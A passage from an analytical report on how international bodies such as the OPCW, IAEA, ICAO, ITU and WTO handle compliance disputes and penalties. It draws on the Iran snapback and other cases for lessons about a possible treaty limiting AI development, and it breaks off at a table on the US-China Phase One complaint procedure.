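Baglihar's pondage comes closest to the ideal, and even there the two sides' figures differed by a factor of six. A number in a treaty therefore helps only if the parties also agree how to calculate it, and the same would apply to a limit in FLOP. The most important condition may be that the correction is limited. India could lower a crest by 1.5 metres, still have its power station, and call the result a victory at home. A ruling on the meaning of "sound design" affects every future dam, so the losing government has far more reason to resist it.

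These conditions depend on how a question is framed, and either party can reframe it. Pakistan turned a complaint about intakes into one about the treaty's restrictions. India did the reverse when it argued that flushing was a matter for an engineer, although it involved a general rule about the use of reservoirs. A list of 23 subjects did not prevent either move, because almost any technical criterion contains a word that somebody can dispute.

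A better-drafted treaty could let one person assign each complaint. It could also let an expert refer a disputed phrase to judges and continue measuring while they decide. Lino and the court have improvised something like this. He invited both governments to comment on the court's 2025 award, and the court has said it will take his proceedings into account, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). In May 2026 he issued instructions for modelling specialists to help him, while the judges ruled on pondage, which he considers the natural place to start. India can rejoin his proceedings at any time.

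## Elected councils that judge their own members

India's boycott could not stop the Indus court from ruling. Some international organisations also keep an accused member from blocking a decision, but they have a group of member states, rather than outside judges, vote on whether it has broken the rules. The table compares four bodies that do this or something close to it.

| Body | Members | Votes needed for a finding | Source of facts | What can follow |
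| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 41 states, elected by region for two years | Two-thirds of all members (28) | Declarations, inspectors and outside laboratories | A deadline to put things right, loss of rights by vote of the full membership, referral to the United Nations |
| Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 35 states, of which 22 are elected and the outgoing Board designates 13 | More votes for than against | Inspectors, samples and information from member states | Loss of technical aid, referral to the UN Security Council |
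| Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 36 states, elected for three years | A majority of all members (19), with the parties to the dispute not voting | Written evidence and hearings | Loss of voting rights, a ban on an airline that defies a ruling |
| Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 12 individuals, elected by the member states | Unanimity if possible, otherwise two-thirds (8) | Reports and measurements from governments | A published finding, cancellation of some frequency registrations |

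The members of the Radio Regulations Board do not represent governments, so it is not strictly an elected council, but its rulings are useful to compare with those of the other three.

### Inspections on request

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned the production, possession and use of chemical weapons since 1997. Member states declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. Laboratories outside the organisation analyse samples. These laboratories must take part in proficiency tests to keep that role, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

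A government that doubts another member's compliance can start with a written question, which the other state must answer within ten days. It can also ask the Executive Council to send the question on its behalf, with the same deadline. If the doubt remains after 60 days, it can request a special session of the full membership. In October 2021, 45 states used the procedure to ask Russia about the nerve-agent poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, mostly with questions of its own.

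Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not that state has declared it. The convention's text, published by the University of Oslo, gives the accused state no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes 31 of 41 votes, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes to let the inspection proceed. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

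The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter, though they can watch the exits in the meantime. Once inside, they have 84 hours to inspect it. The host may cover equipment, put away papers and let the inspectors into only the rooms they pick at random, but it must try to show by other means that whatever it hides has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

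### Why nobody has requested one

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. The United States has publicly declared Russia, Syria and Iran in breach of the convention without requesting an inspection in any of them. Supporters of the convention sometimes argue that the threat of inspection is enough to deter cheating, but that can't fully explain the lack of requests. The voting rule isn't the obstacle either, since the United States could easily find eleven friendly members on the council.

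The risk of finding nothing is a better explanation. The notice period and the delay at the perimeter can total five days, enough time to empty a small laboratory, although samples might still show traces. If inspectors found nothing, a government that had cheated would hold a clean report from a respected organisation. The accuser also has to name the site and describe its concern, which may reveal how it found out.

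Governments also worry about inspections of their own sites. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the convention contains no such exception. If the United States requested a challenge inspection, it would invite a request in return, and then an argument over whether the president could use that law to refuse.

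Accusers have had less confrontational options than demanding an inspection. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples in England. They confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent without anyone having to enter Russia. Long disuse has probably made states more reluctant to demand an inspection, because the first request after so many years would look like a serious escalation.

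### Syria

Syria did not belong to the convention in August 2013, when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia persuaded President Bashar al-Assad to give up his chemical weapons. On 27 September the Executive Council adopted a destruction plan by consensus, and the UN Security Council endorsed it the same day. The plan let inspectors visit any site that a member state linked to the Syrian programme, unless the OPCW's director-general thought the visit was unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. This resembled a challenge inspection, but no government had to make a formal accusation. By late June 2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

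The consensus did not last. Further attacks with chlorine and sarin followed, and a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed Assad's forces for several of them. Russia vetoed the renewal of that team's mandate in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible, and in April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks.

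In July 2020 the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. The decision received one more vote than it needed. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full membership voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

Losing a vote in The Hague did Assad little harm, and OPCW experts never accepted his declaration as complete. They did not begin visiting suspected undeclared sites until 2025, after rebels had overthrown him and the new government let them in. The difference between 2013 and 2020 was that in 2013 the United States was threatening force and Russia supported the plan, and neither was true in 2020. The evidence had, if anything, improved by then.

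### The special inspection in North Korea

The IAEA checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors always includes the leading nuclear states, because the outgoing Board designates 13 members largely for their advanced nuclear technology.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples suggested that there had been several operations and that North Korea might have separated more plutonium. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that seemed to hold waste from this work. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked for a special inspection, which the agency can request at undeclared sites. North Korea refused and said the sites were military.

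The Board looked at the photographs in a closed session and gave North Korea a month to admit the inspectors. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it had accepted inspections. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2 (China and Libya), with 4 abstentions.

The Board went from request to referral in less than two months, much faster than the joint commissions usually settled a complaint. The Security Council, where China had a veto, only called on North Korea to comply. The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. Their 1994 agreement froze the plutonium programme and put off the question of the waste sites, and the inspection never took place. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA has not demanded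 a special inspection of an unwilling state since the North Korean case.

### The finding on Iran

Inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. The investigation began in 2018, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, and by June 2024 Iran had not explained the traces at two of the sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to "non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement", according to a resolution that Reuters saw and the Kyabram Free Press reported. The table shows six Board votes on Iran since June 2024.

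| Date | Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Censure over the undeclared sites | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| November 2024 | Second censure | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demand for full cooperation and information on uranium stocks | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 |
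| September 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Iran responded to the 2025 finding on the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Israel could not have prepared a campaign of that size overnight, so the vote did not cause it. But the timing made it easier for Iran to treat the agency as part of the attack.

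Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites ever since. After the November 2025 resolution, it cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Britain, France and Germany had already brought back UN sanctions that September through a separate procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal.

The Board took fifteen months to send its finding to the Security Council because doing so required a second resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions in the Council. Iran's ambassador told the agency that inspections were "materially impossible" during a war, while a deputy foreign minister accused Iran's opponents of bombing the sites and then using the disruption as a pretext. Their objection was reasonable for the bombed sites,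 but the original complaint concerned questions that Iran had left unanswered for years before the bombing began.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran has 972 pounds (about 441 kg) of uranium enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has been unable to verify the stock since June 2025, so it now knows less about Iran's most dangerous material than it did when the Board made its finding. The war is the main reason, but inspectors were also losing access in North Korea just as it was found non-compliant.

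### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands, which had lost many citizens, brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, which prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

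On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council decided that the claims against Russia over the downing of Flight MH17 were well founded in fact and in law, according to ICAO. It was the first time the Council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between member states, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case*. Governments had brought only a handful of cases since the 1940s and settled or abandoned most of them. The applicants also wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them and wanted the Council itself to help with the talks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*.

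ICAO has no inspectors for such cases, so the Council heard arguments and read what the parties submitted. Much of that material came from a long criminal investigation led by the Netherlands. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. The Council therefore relied heavily on the accusers' evidence, and Russia now cites that reliance as a ground for objection.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia's main argument is that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no power to hear the dispute. Russia also contests the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the attribution of the attack to Russia and the extent of the Council's powers. Its foreign ministry complained of "fatal procedural violations", according to AP (2025).

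The MH17 appeal still appears to be pending. The court took two years to decide the last appeals from the Council, which concerned the closure of airspace to Qatar, and at that pace it would rule on this one in late 2027. In the Qatar cases, the judges rejected a complaint that the Council had treated the parties unfairly, but those appeals concerned only whether the Council could hear the dispute. Judges have never reviewed the Council's findings of fact about an attack on an airliner.

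RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17 downing, challenging ICAO findings* (2025) reports that Russia has repeated the accusation of bias. The accusation looks weak as a challenge to the outcome, because a Dutch criminal court had already traced the missile launcher to a Russian brigade in 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible in July 2025. The Council's ruling has changed little so far, since Russia still denies responsibility and has paid nothing.

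### Iran's complaint about Starlink

Radio signals cross borders, so governments register their satellites' frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union and promise not to interfere with each other's signals. When they can't settle a complaint, they can take it to the Radio Regulations Board. Its members must act as "custodians of an international public trust" and stay out of decisions that directly concern their own governments.

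Iran complained to the Board in March 2023 about Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. ITU rules forbid operating a transmitter without a licence from the government of the country where it is located, and Iran had not licensed Starlink. People had smuggled terminals into Iran and used them with accounts registered abroad. This let Iranians get round state censorship, which gave other governments a reason not to help Iran shut off the terminals.

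The complaint went first to Norway, which had registered the network with the ITU. According to the Board's decisions, collected in ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, Iran tested a terminal on its own territory and reported that it worked. The United States said that an operator could not practicably check where every terminal was. The Board pointed out that users in Iran were receiving a warning in English and Persian, so the system could apparently locate them. It also noted that Starlink had switched off terminals by location in other countries, including more than 2,500 in one area.

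Starlink disabled the individual terminals that Iran identified, but not the rest. Norway argued that no rule explicitly required it to do more. In July 2025 the Board answered that the duty to cooperate "to the maximum extent possible" implied that an operator should switch terminals off remotely if it could. The United States rejected this reading and later said that the Board was exceeding its mandate. Both sides had some basis for their view. The text does not mention remote shutdown, but the duty to cooperate would have little effect if an operator could ignore the only method that works.

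In March 2026, three years after the first complaint, the Board concluded that Norway was not complying. It also concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. According to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), neither Norway nor the United States had replied by the July meeting, and the Board repeated its requests. It will raise the problem at the next world radio conference, in 2027, where governments can change the rules. Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026) reported that Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador on 4 October because the terminals were still working.

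The Board has more power over its own register. At the same July meeting it cancelled the frequencies of a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, because China had not answered a request and two reminders to show that the network was in use. An existing rule allowed this cancellation, whereas Norway lost nothing by staying silent because no rule let the Board act in its case.

### Interference with satellite navigation

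The Board has also handled complaints about jamming, which drowns out navigation signals, and spoofing, which imitates them so that receivers calculate a false position. Both can mislead aircraft and ships. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* documents the two main cases, which ended very differently.

Jordan complained in 2024 about signals coming from the west, and Egypt later made a similar complaint. Israel initially said it could find no matching source on its territory. ITU officials brought the three governments together on 10 July 2025. Israel promised to transmit only when there was an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By November nobody had complained again, and the Board treated the case as resolved. The promise was specific enough for Israel's neighbours to check, but it still allowed Israel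 to jam in an emergency. The resolution came before a new war with Iran began in early 2026.

Russia did not accept any such arrangement in the Baltic. Estonia and its neighbours had repeatedly approached the Russian authorities without success, according to *GPS disruptions in Baltic states brought to attention of UN sec-gen* (The Baltic Times, 2025). Measurements traced the GPS interference to Russian territory. In July 2025 the Board noted that Russia was causing it deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and said that a war between two countries did not excuse endangering others. A year later the interference had continued and spread to mobile telephone networks near the border with Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Lithuania met Russian officials in March 2026, but Russia did not answer its later reports.

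Some of the affected states have turned to other methods. In January 2026 fourteen coastal states published an open letter on enforcing maritime law in the Baltic and North Sea. The RNT Foundation (2026), an American group that campaigns for reliable navigation signals, thinks this could put pressure on Russia because ships bound for St Petersburg and Kaliningrad must pass through those waters. According to ICAO's *ITU Regulations and Actions to protect the RNSS from Harmful Interference*, ITU members can also agree to compulsory arbitration, but only by accepting an optional protocol.

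Norway has both disputed the Board's authority and relied on it. In the month that the Board found Norway in breach over Starlink, Norway joined ten other governments in a complaint about interference (ITU, *Submission from the Administrations of Estonia, Finland, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Moldova*, 2026). States that depend on such bodies for protection weaken them by ignoring unwelcome rulings, though Norway's refusal to comply probably has little influence on the Russian armed forces.

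### Do members vote with their allies?

The IAEA votes are the best test of the charge that council members vote by alliance. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the 19 governments that supported the June 2025 finding. Ten belonged to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea were close American allies. Russia and China voted against, as did Burkina Faso, whose military government had turned to Russia for support. In November 2025, Niger, which had a similar government, cast the third vote against.

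An earlier vote strengthens the charge. In February 2006, the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. Iran was concealing nuclear work then too. The main change by 2025 was in relations between Russia, China and the West.

Yet alliances do not explain all the votes. Governments without strong commitments to either side also seem to have responded to Iran's conduct. Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco supported the 2025 finding. The same 35 governments sat on the Board in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, and the number voting against Iran rose from 19 to 21 to 23 as Iran continued to exclude inspectors. American and European lobbying may account for some of these votes.

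The Radio Regulations Board shows less sign of alliances. Its members ruled for Iran against Norway and the United States, and for the Baltic states against Russia. In July 2026 they also urged Ukraine to follow the rules after Russia complained that someone on Ukrainian territory was jamming one of its television satellites. They declined to consider Iran's complaints about a hostile television channel and about bomb damage to its networks, because neither fell within their mandate. Serving as individuals and ruling on narrow technical questions probably helps the members stay independent. Governments may also tolerate this independence because most of the Board's rulings harm their interests so little.

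A council can reach a conclusion by majority where a joint commission would deadlock, which is the usual defence of councils. A commission of Americans and Iranians would never have agreed on the finding of June 2025, just as the four neutral states in Korea never agreed on the jets at Ŭiju. The outcome also depends on how large a majority the rules require. The OPCW's standard of two-thirds of all members would have required 24 votes on the IAEA Board, and neither the finding of 2025 nor the referral of 2026 would have passed.

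A council's finding has the most effect when the great powers then act on it together. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran after the 2006 referral, with Russia and China voting in favor, but it did not sanction North Korea after the 1993 referral because China was unwilling. A council can therefore do a good deal about a violation by a smaller state if the great powers agree to press that state. If the accused is a great power or is protected by one, the council's majority can record the violation but can do little to end it.

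Elections also let the other members exclude a great power. Russia failed to win a seat on the ICAO Council in 2022 and on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023. Its absence makes findings against it easier to pass, but also gives Russia another reason to reject them. The IAEA avoids this by designating the leading nuclear states to its Board, so Russia and China sat on it for every vote on Iran.

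## Deadlines, vetoes and automatic penalties

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. A default like this determines what happens when members disagree, and so which side has to find the votes. A deadline limits how long a party can delay a decision. Negotiators combined defaults with deadlines in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) so that an accused government could not escape a penalty by stalling.

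### The Iran deal's complaint procedure

In July 2015 Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. If Iran later cheated, Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions, so the Western governments wanted a way to restore the old ones without a vote that either could block.

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the Iran nuclear deal, whose text is attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), set out the dispute procedure. The table shows the longest the procedure could take without an agreed extension.

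| Day | What happens | What the accused can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A participant complains to the Joint Commission, where all eight have a seat | Answer the complaint |
| 0–15 | The commission tries to resolve the issue | Reject a solution, but not extend the deadline alone |
| 15–30 | Foreign ministers discuss it if any participant asks. Alongside or instead of them, a three-member advisory board can give an opinion | Ask for the board and appoint one member |
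| 30–35 | The commission considers the board's opinion | Reject a solution again |
| 35 | The complainant can stop keeping its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both | Nothing |
| 45 | If no Council member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must do so | Look for votes |
| 65 | The sanctions return at midnight GMT unless the Council has adopted that resolution | Before then, persuade the complainant to declare the issue resolved |

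A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. Under snapback, the Council votes on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto it, and the sanctions would return even if the other fourteen members objected.

The complaining state decides for itself whether the problem amounts to "significant non-performance", and nobody has to make a compliance finding first. The advisory board is the only neutral element, and its opinion is not binding. Each side appoints one member and the third must be independent, but paragraph 36 does not specify who chooses the third. No participant appears to have ever convened a board.

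Iran could use the same procedure against the other parties, but restoring UN sanctions would have hurt only Iran. Its real remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments, and the deal records its warning that it would do so if sanctions returned.

### Access to suspected sites

A separate procedure in the deal covered places that Iran had not declared. If IAEA inspectors suspected hidden nuclear work, they first had to explain why and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could request access. Iran and the agency had 14 days from that request to agree on access or another way to settle the matter. The Joint Commission's members then had up to 7 days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 more days to do it, for a total of 24 days.

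The Iran nuclear deal's Joint Commission normally worked by consensus, but five of its eight members could decide questions about inspectors' access to sites. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had the five votes needed to overrule Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal, the other four were one vote short.

The 24-day limit was much longer than the chemical convention's limit of about five days, and the clarification stage before it had no deadline. Uranium is hard to clean up completely, as the traces that inspectors found at undeclared Iranian sites showed. But the deal also banned computer simulations of nuclear explosives, and Iran could have deleted those within hours. If Iran had still refused access on day 24, the other participants could have started the complaint procedure, and UN sanctions might have returned around day 89.

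### The 2020 complaint

The United States was the first participant to abandon the deal. President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, which took away much of what Iran had gained. The procedure gave Iran no useful way to respond. A year later, Iran announced that it would stop keeping some of its commitments, and it exceeded one limit after another.

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) complained to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020. In a statement reproduced in USIP's *Europeans trigger nuclear deal dispute mechanism* (2020), they rejected Iran's claim that it had already used the dispute procedure and was therefore entitled to cut back on its commitments. The British foreign secretary told Parliament that the process gave participants "full control at each and every stage", and that his government was using it to reinforce diplomacy.

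Ten days later the deal's coordinator announced the participants agreed they needed more time (Borrell, 2020, *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants*). Iran Watch's chart *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows they extended the discussion indefinitely on 4 February. Extensions required consensus, so the Europeans must have accepted this one. They wanted to save the deal, and the penalty they could trigger would probably have ended it.

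The United States then tried to use snapback itself in August 2020. It argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not remove a right the Security Council had granted (United States (2020)). The E3 replied that a state which had withdrawn was no longer a participant, and that its notice was "incapable of having legal effect" (E3, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020)). The wording gave the American reading some support, since paragraph 10 of the resolution lists the United States. But nobody had the authority to decide between the two readings, and most governments ignored the American notice.

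### Snapback in 2025

The power to trigger snapback was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025. In July, after the American and Israeli bombing of Iran, the E3 offered a one-time extension if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not accept, and the E3 notified the Security Council on 28 August.

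The E3's *Letter dated 28 August 2025* (2025) lists the alleged breaches, mostly with figures from inspectors' reports. In November 2019, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was less than twice the permitted amount. By September 2025, it was 48 times the limit, according to the E3 (2025).

South Korea, as president of the Council, presented the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September, four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. The draft was five votes short, so no permanent member needed to veto it. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which the Council rejected by the same margin a week after the first vote. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

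Iran, Russia and China argued that the E3 had skipped steps in the complaint procedure and broken their own commitments, partly by keeping some national sanctions (Security Council Report (2025)). Iran's mission to the UN also cited the failed American attempt of 2020 as a precedent. The E3 pointed to their complaint of January 2020 and the meetings that followed it.

The E3 seem to have the better case, because they had never withdrawn from the deal and the coordinator had formally acknowledged their complaint. But the extension was open-ended and nobody had recorded that the first 35 days were over, which left some room for argument. Snapback removed the need to win a vote on Iran's conduct, but it led to a dispute over whether the E3 had triggered it properly, and the deal named no one to settle that either.

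### Disputed sanctions in 2026

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could hinder enforcement. Snapback revived a Security Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report on violations. The Secretary-General proposed members for the panel, but the Council never reached the consensus needed to approve them (Nichols (2026), *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). At one Council meeting, France complained that two members had also objected to the committee's quarterly report (United Nations (2026)).

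On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. Eleven Security Council members voted for the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)). Russia told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that there was no legal basis for even holding the meeting, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The mandate expired on 26 September. Western governments regard the sanctions as binding, while Iran, Russia and China regard them as void. France has said it will study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team run by willing governments, like the one set up after a Russian veto ended expert monitoring of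 sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

### Automatic rulings at the WTO

Until 1995, a trade ruling took effect only if every government accepted it, including the loser. The European Community used this veto to block two rulings against its rules on banana imports, in 1993 and 1994. Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding, WTO members now adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it, which the winner has no reason to do. This is known as negative consensus.

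The table shows the main decisions after the two governments have had 60 days to negotiate.

| Decision | Time limit | If members disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set up a panel, usually of three people | The second meeting at which the complainant asks | The panel goes ahead |
| Choose the panel's members | 20 days | The WTO's director-general chooses if either side asks |
| Adopt the panel's ruling | 60 days after publication, unless a party appeals | The ruling stands |
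| Adopt a ruling on appeal | 30 days after publication | The ruling stands |
| Authorise retaliation | 30 days after the period for compliance ends | The complainant can retaliate, though an arbitrator may first set the amount |
| Appoint a member of the Appellate Body | None | The seat stays empty |

The European Union had blocked earlier rulings against it in the banana dispute, but it could not block a new one in 1997. It still failed to comply, so in 1999 WTO members authorised the United States to retaliate against European trade worth $191.4 million a year. The two sides did not settle until 2009.

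### Empty seats on the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. They served four-year terms, and WTO members had to agree on every appointment by ordinary consensus, so a single government could block any of them. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. It complained that the Appellate Body regularly missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own past rulings as precedent and created obligations that governments had never accepted. The complaint about deadlines was fair, and other governments agreed with some of the remaining complaints.

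On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members of the WTO's Appellate Body ended, which left too few to hear an appeal. This also weakened the panels that rule first, because WTO governments cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can now block the ruling by appealing to a body with no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

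The UN expert panel on Iran and the Appellate Body had the same weakness. In each case, the drafters removed the veto over the penalty or ruling but kept it over appointing the people who had to do the work. This kind of obstruction would have been much harder if members could serve until replaced, or if an outside official could fill a seat after a fixed period.

### The interim appeal arrangement

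In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses an existing rule that lets parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. Participating governments commit not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body in disputes with one another. If one of them wants to appeal, it asks the panel to suspend its work before the ruling is published, and three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the appeal. They aim to finish within 90 days. Their award binds the parties without a vote of the membership, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply. Britain joined in 2025, but the United States has not.

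The arrangement's most important technology case so far concerned lawsuits over patents for mobile networks. Phone makers need licences for the patented inventions in standards such as 4G and 5G, and they often disagree with patent owners about the price. In 2020 Chinese courts began ordering patent owners not to pursue such cases in foreign courts, with fines of up to 1 million yuan a day for disobedience. The European Union complained in February 2022 that this kept European companies from enforcing their European patents.

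China had no written law requiring these orders, so the European Union had to prove that a policy existed by using five court decisions, one of which the Chinese authorities had not published, and statements by Chinese judges and officials. The panel accepted that a policy existed but rejected most of the European claims about its legality. The European Union appealed on 22 April 2025. On 21 July, 90 days later, the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main point. They held that a government must not frustrate the protection that other members give to patents in their own territories. China had 90 days to comply.

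The whole case took almost three and a half years, so the short appeal did little to help a company that needed an answer in 2022. The case does show that China will accept binding arbitration by outsiders in a dispute about advanced technology, at least when the issue is commercial and China has agreed to the procedure beforehand.

### The national security exception

Governments are much less willing to let outsiders judge their security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain cases, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and war or "other emergency in international relations". A member can also withhold information if disclosing it would harm its security.

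The United States has long argued that the words "it considers" in the WTO's security exception let each government decide for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a case Ukraine had brought against Russia over transit restrictions. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measures have a plausible connection to it. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency. In December 2022 other panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not meet the test. The United States said it would not let the WTO decide what its security required, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals.

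Three days after the first of those rulings, China filed a complaint about American export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The treaty generally prohibits restrictions on exports, so the American defence would depend largely on Article XXI. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, and China does not appear to have asked for a panel. China's case would have been difficult because the military-supply clause has a wide reach when chips have both military and civilian uses, and the United States could have withheld its intelligence about who was using them.

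In 2025, China also cited national security when it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It had defended earlier export quotas on these metals largely on environmental grounds, but it lost a WTO case over them in 2014 and dropped the quotas the following year. An agreement limiting AI development could hardly include an exception as broad as Article XXI, because both governments already regard the most advanced AI as a security matter and could invoke the exception for almost anything the agreement covered.

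### Automatic penalties and the incentive to leave

A government that cannot block a penalty has less reason to remain in the agreement. Suppose membership is worth 10 points a year to a government and a penalty takes away 30. If the government expects to be penalized in one year out of five, it still gains 4 points a year on average (10 − 0.2 × 30). If it expects a penalty in two years out of five, it loses 2 points a year on average and would do better to leave. Because this decision depends on the penalties a government expects, even one that is complying may leave if it thinks its rivals will abuse the procedure.

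This assumes that a state can avoid the penalty by leaving. Iran could not escape UN sanctions by abandoning the nuclear deal, because those sanctions bind all UN members. But such a penalty loses much of its force once imposed. Before the snapback, Iranian officials had warned that it might lead Iran to leave the NPT as well. American sanctions had also reduced the value of the sanctions relief Iran still received, which helps explain why the threat of snapback did so little to restrain Iran after 2018.

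The size of a penalty also affects whether accusers are willing to use it. WTO retaliation is supposed to match the harm done, so a government can use it in a dispute over bananas without endangering the whole organisation. Snapback restored six resolutions at once, whether Iran was slightly over a limit or 48 times over it. That made it too drastic for the first breaches in 2019, and by the time the E3 used it, Iran had already produced the uranium. A smaller automatic penalty, such as pausing one category of sanctions relief, would have been easier to impose early, although it probably would not have kept Iran within the limits while the American sanctions remained.

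## What the United States and China have accepted between themselves

The United States and China wrote their most detailed procedure for handling each other's complaints into the Phase One trade deal of 15 January 2020. The deal paused a tariff war. China promised to buy more American exports and better protect foreign companies' technology, and the United States eased some tariffs. Both governments expected accusations of cheating and gave outsiders no part in judging those accusations.

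### Complaints under the Phase One deal

Each government set up an office for complaints, headed in Washington by a deputy trade representative and in Beijing by a vice minister. A government that suspects a breach writes to the other government's office, which assesses the complaint against its own government. The table shows the steps for handling a complaint under the *Economic and Trade Agreement*, as published by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR).

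| Step | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
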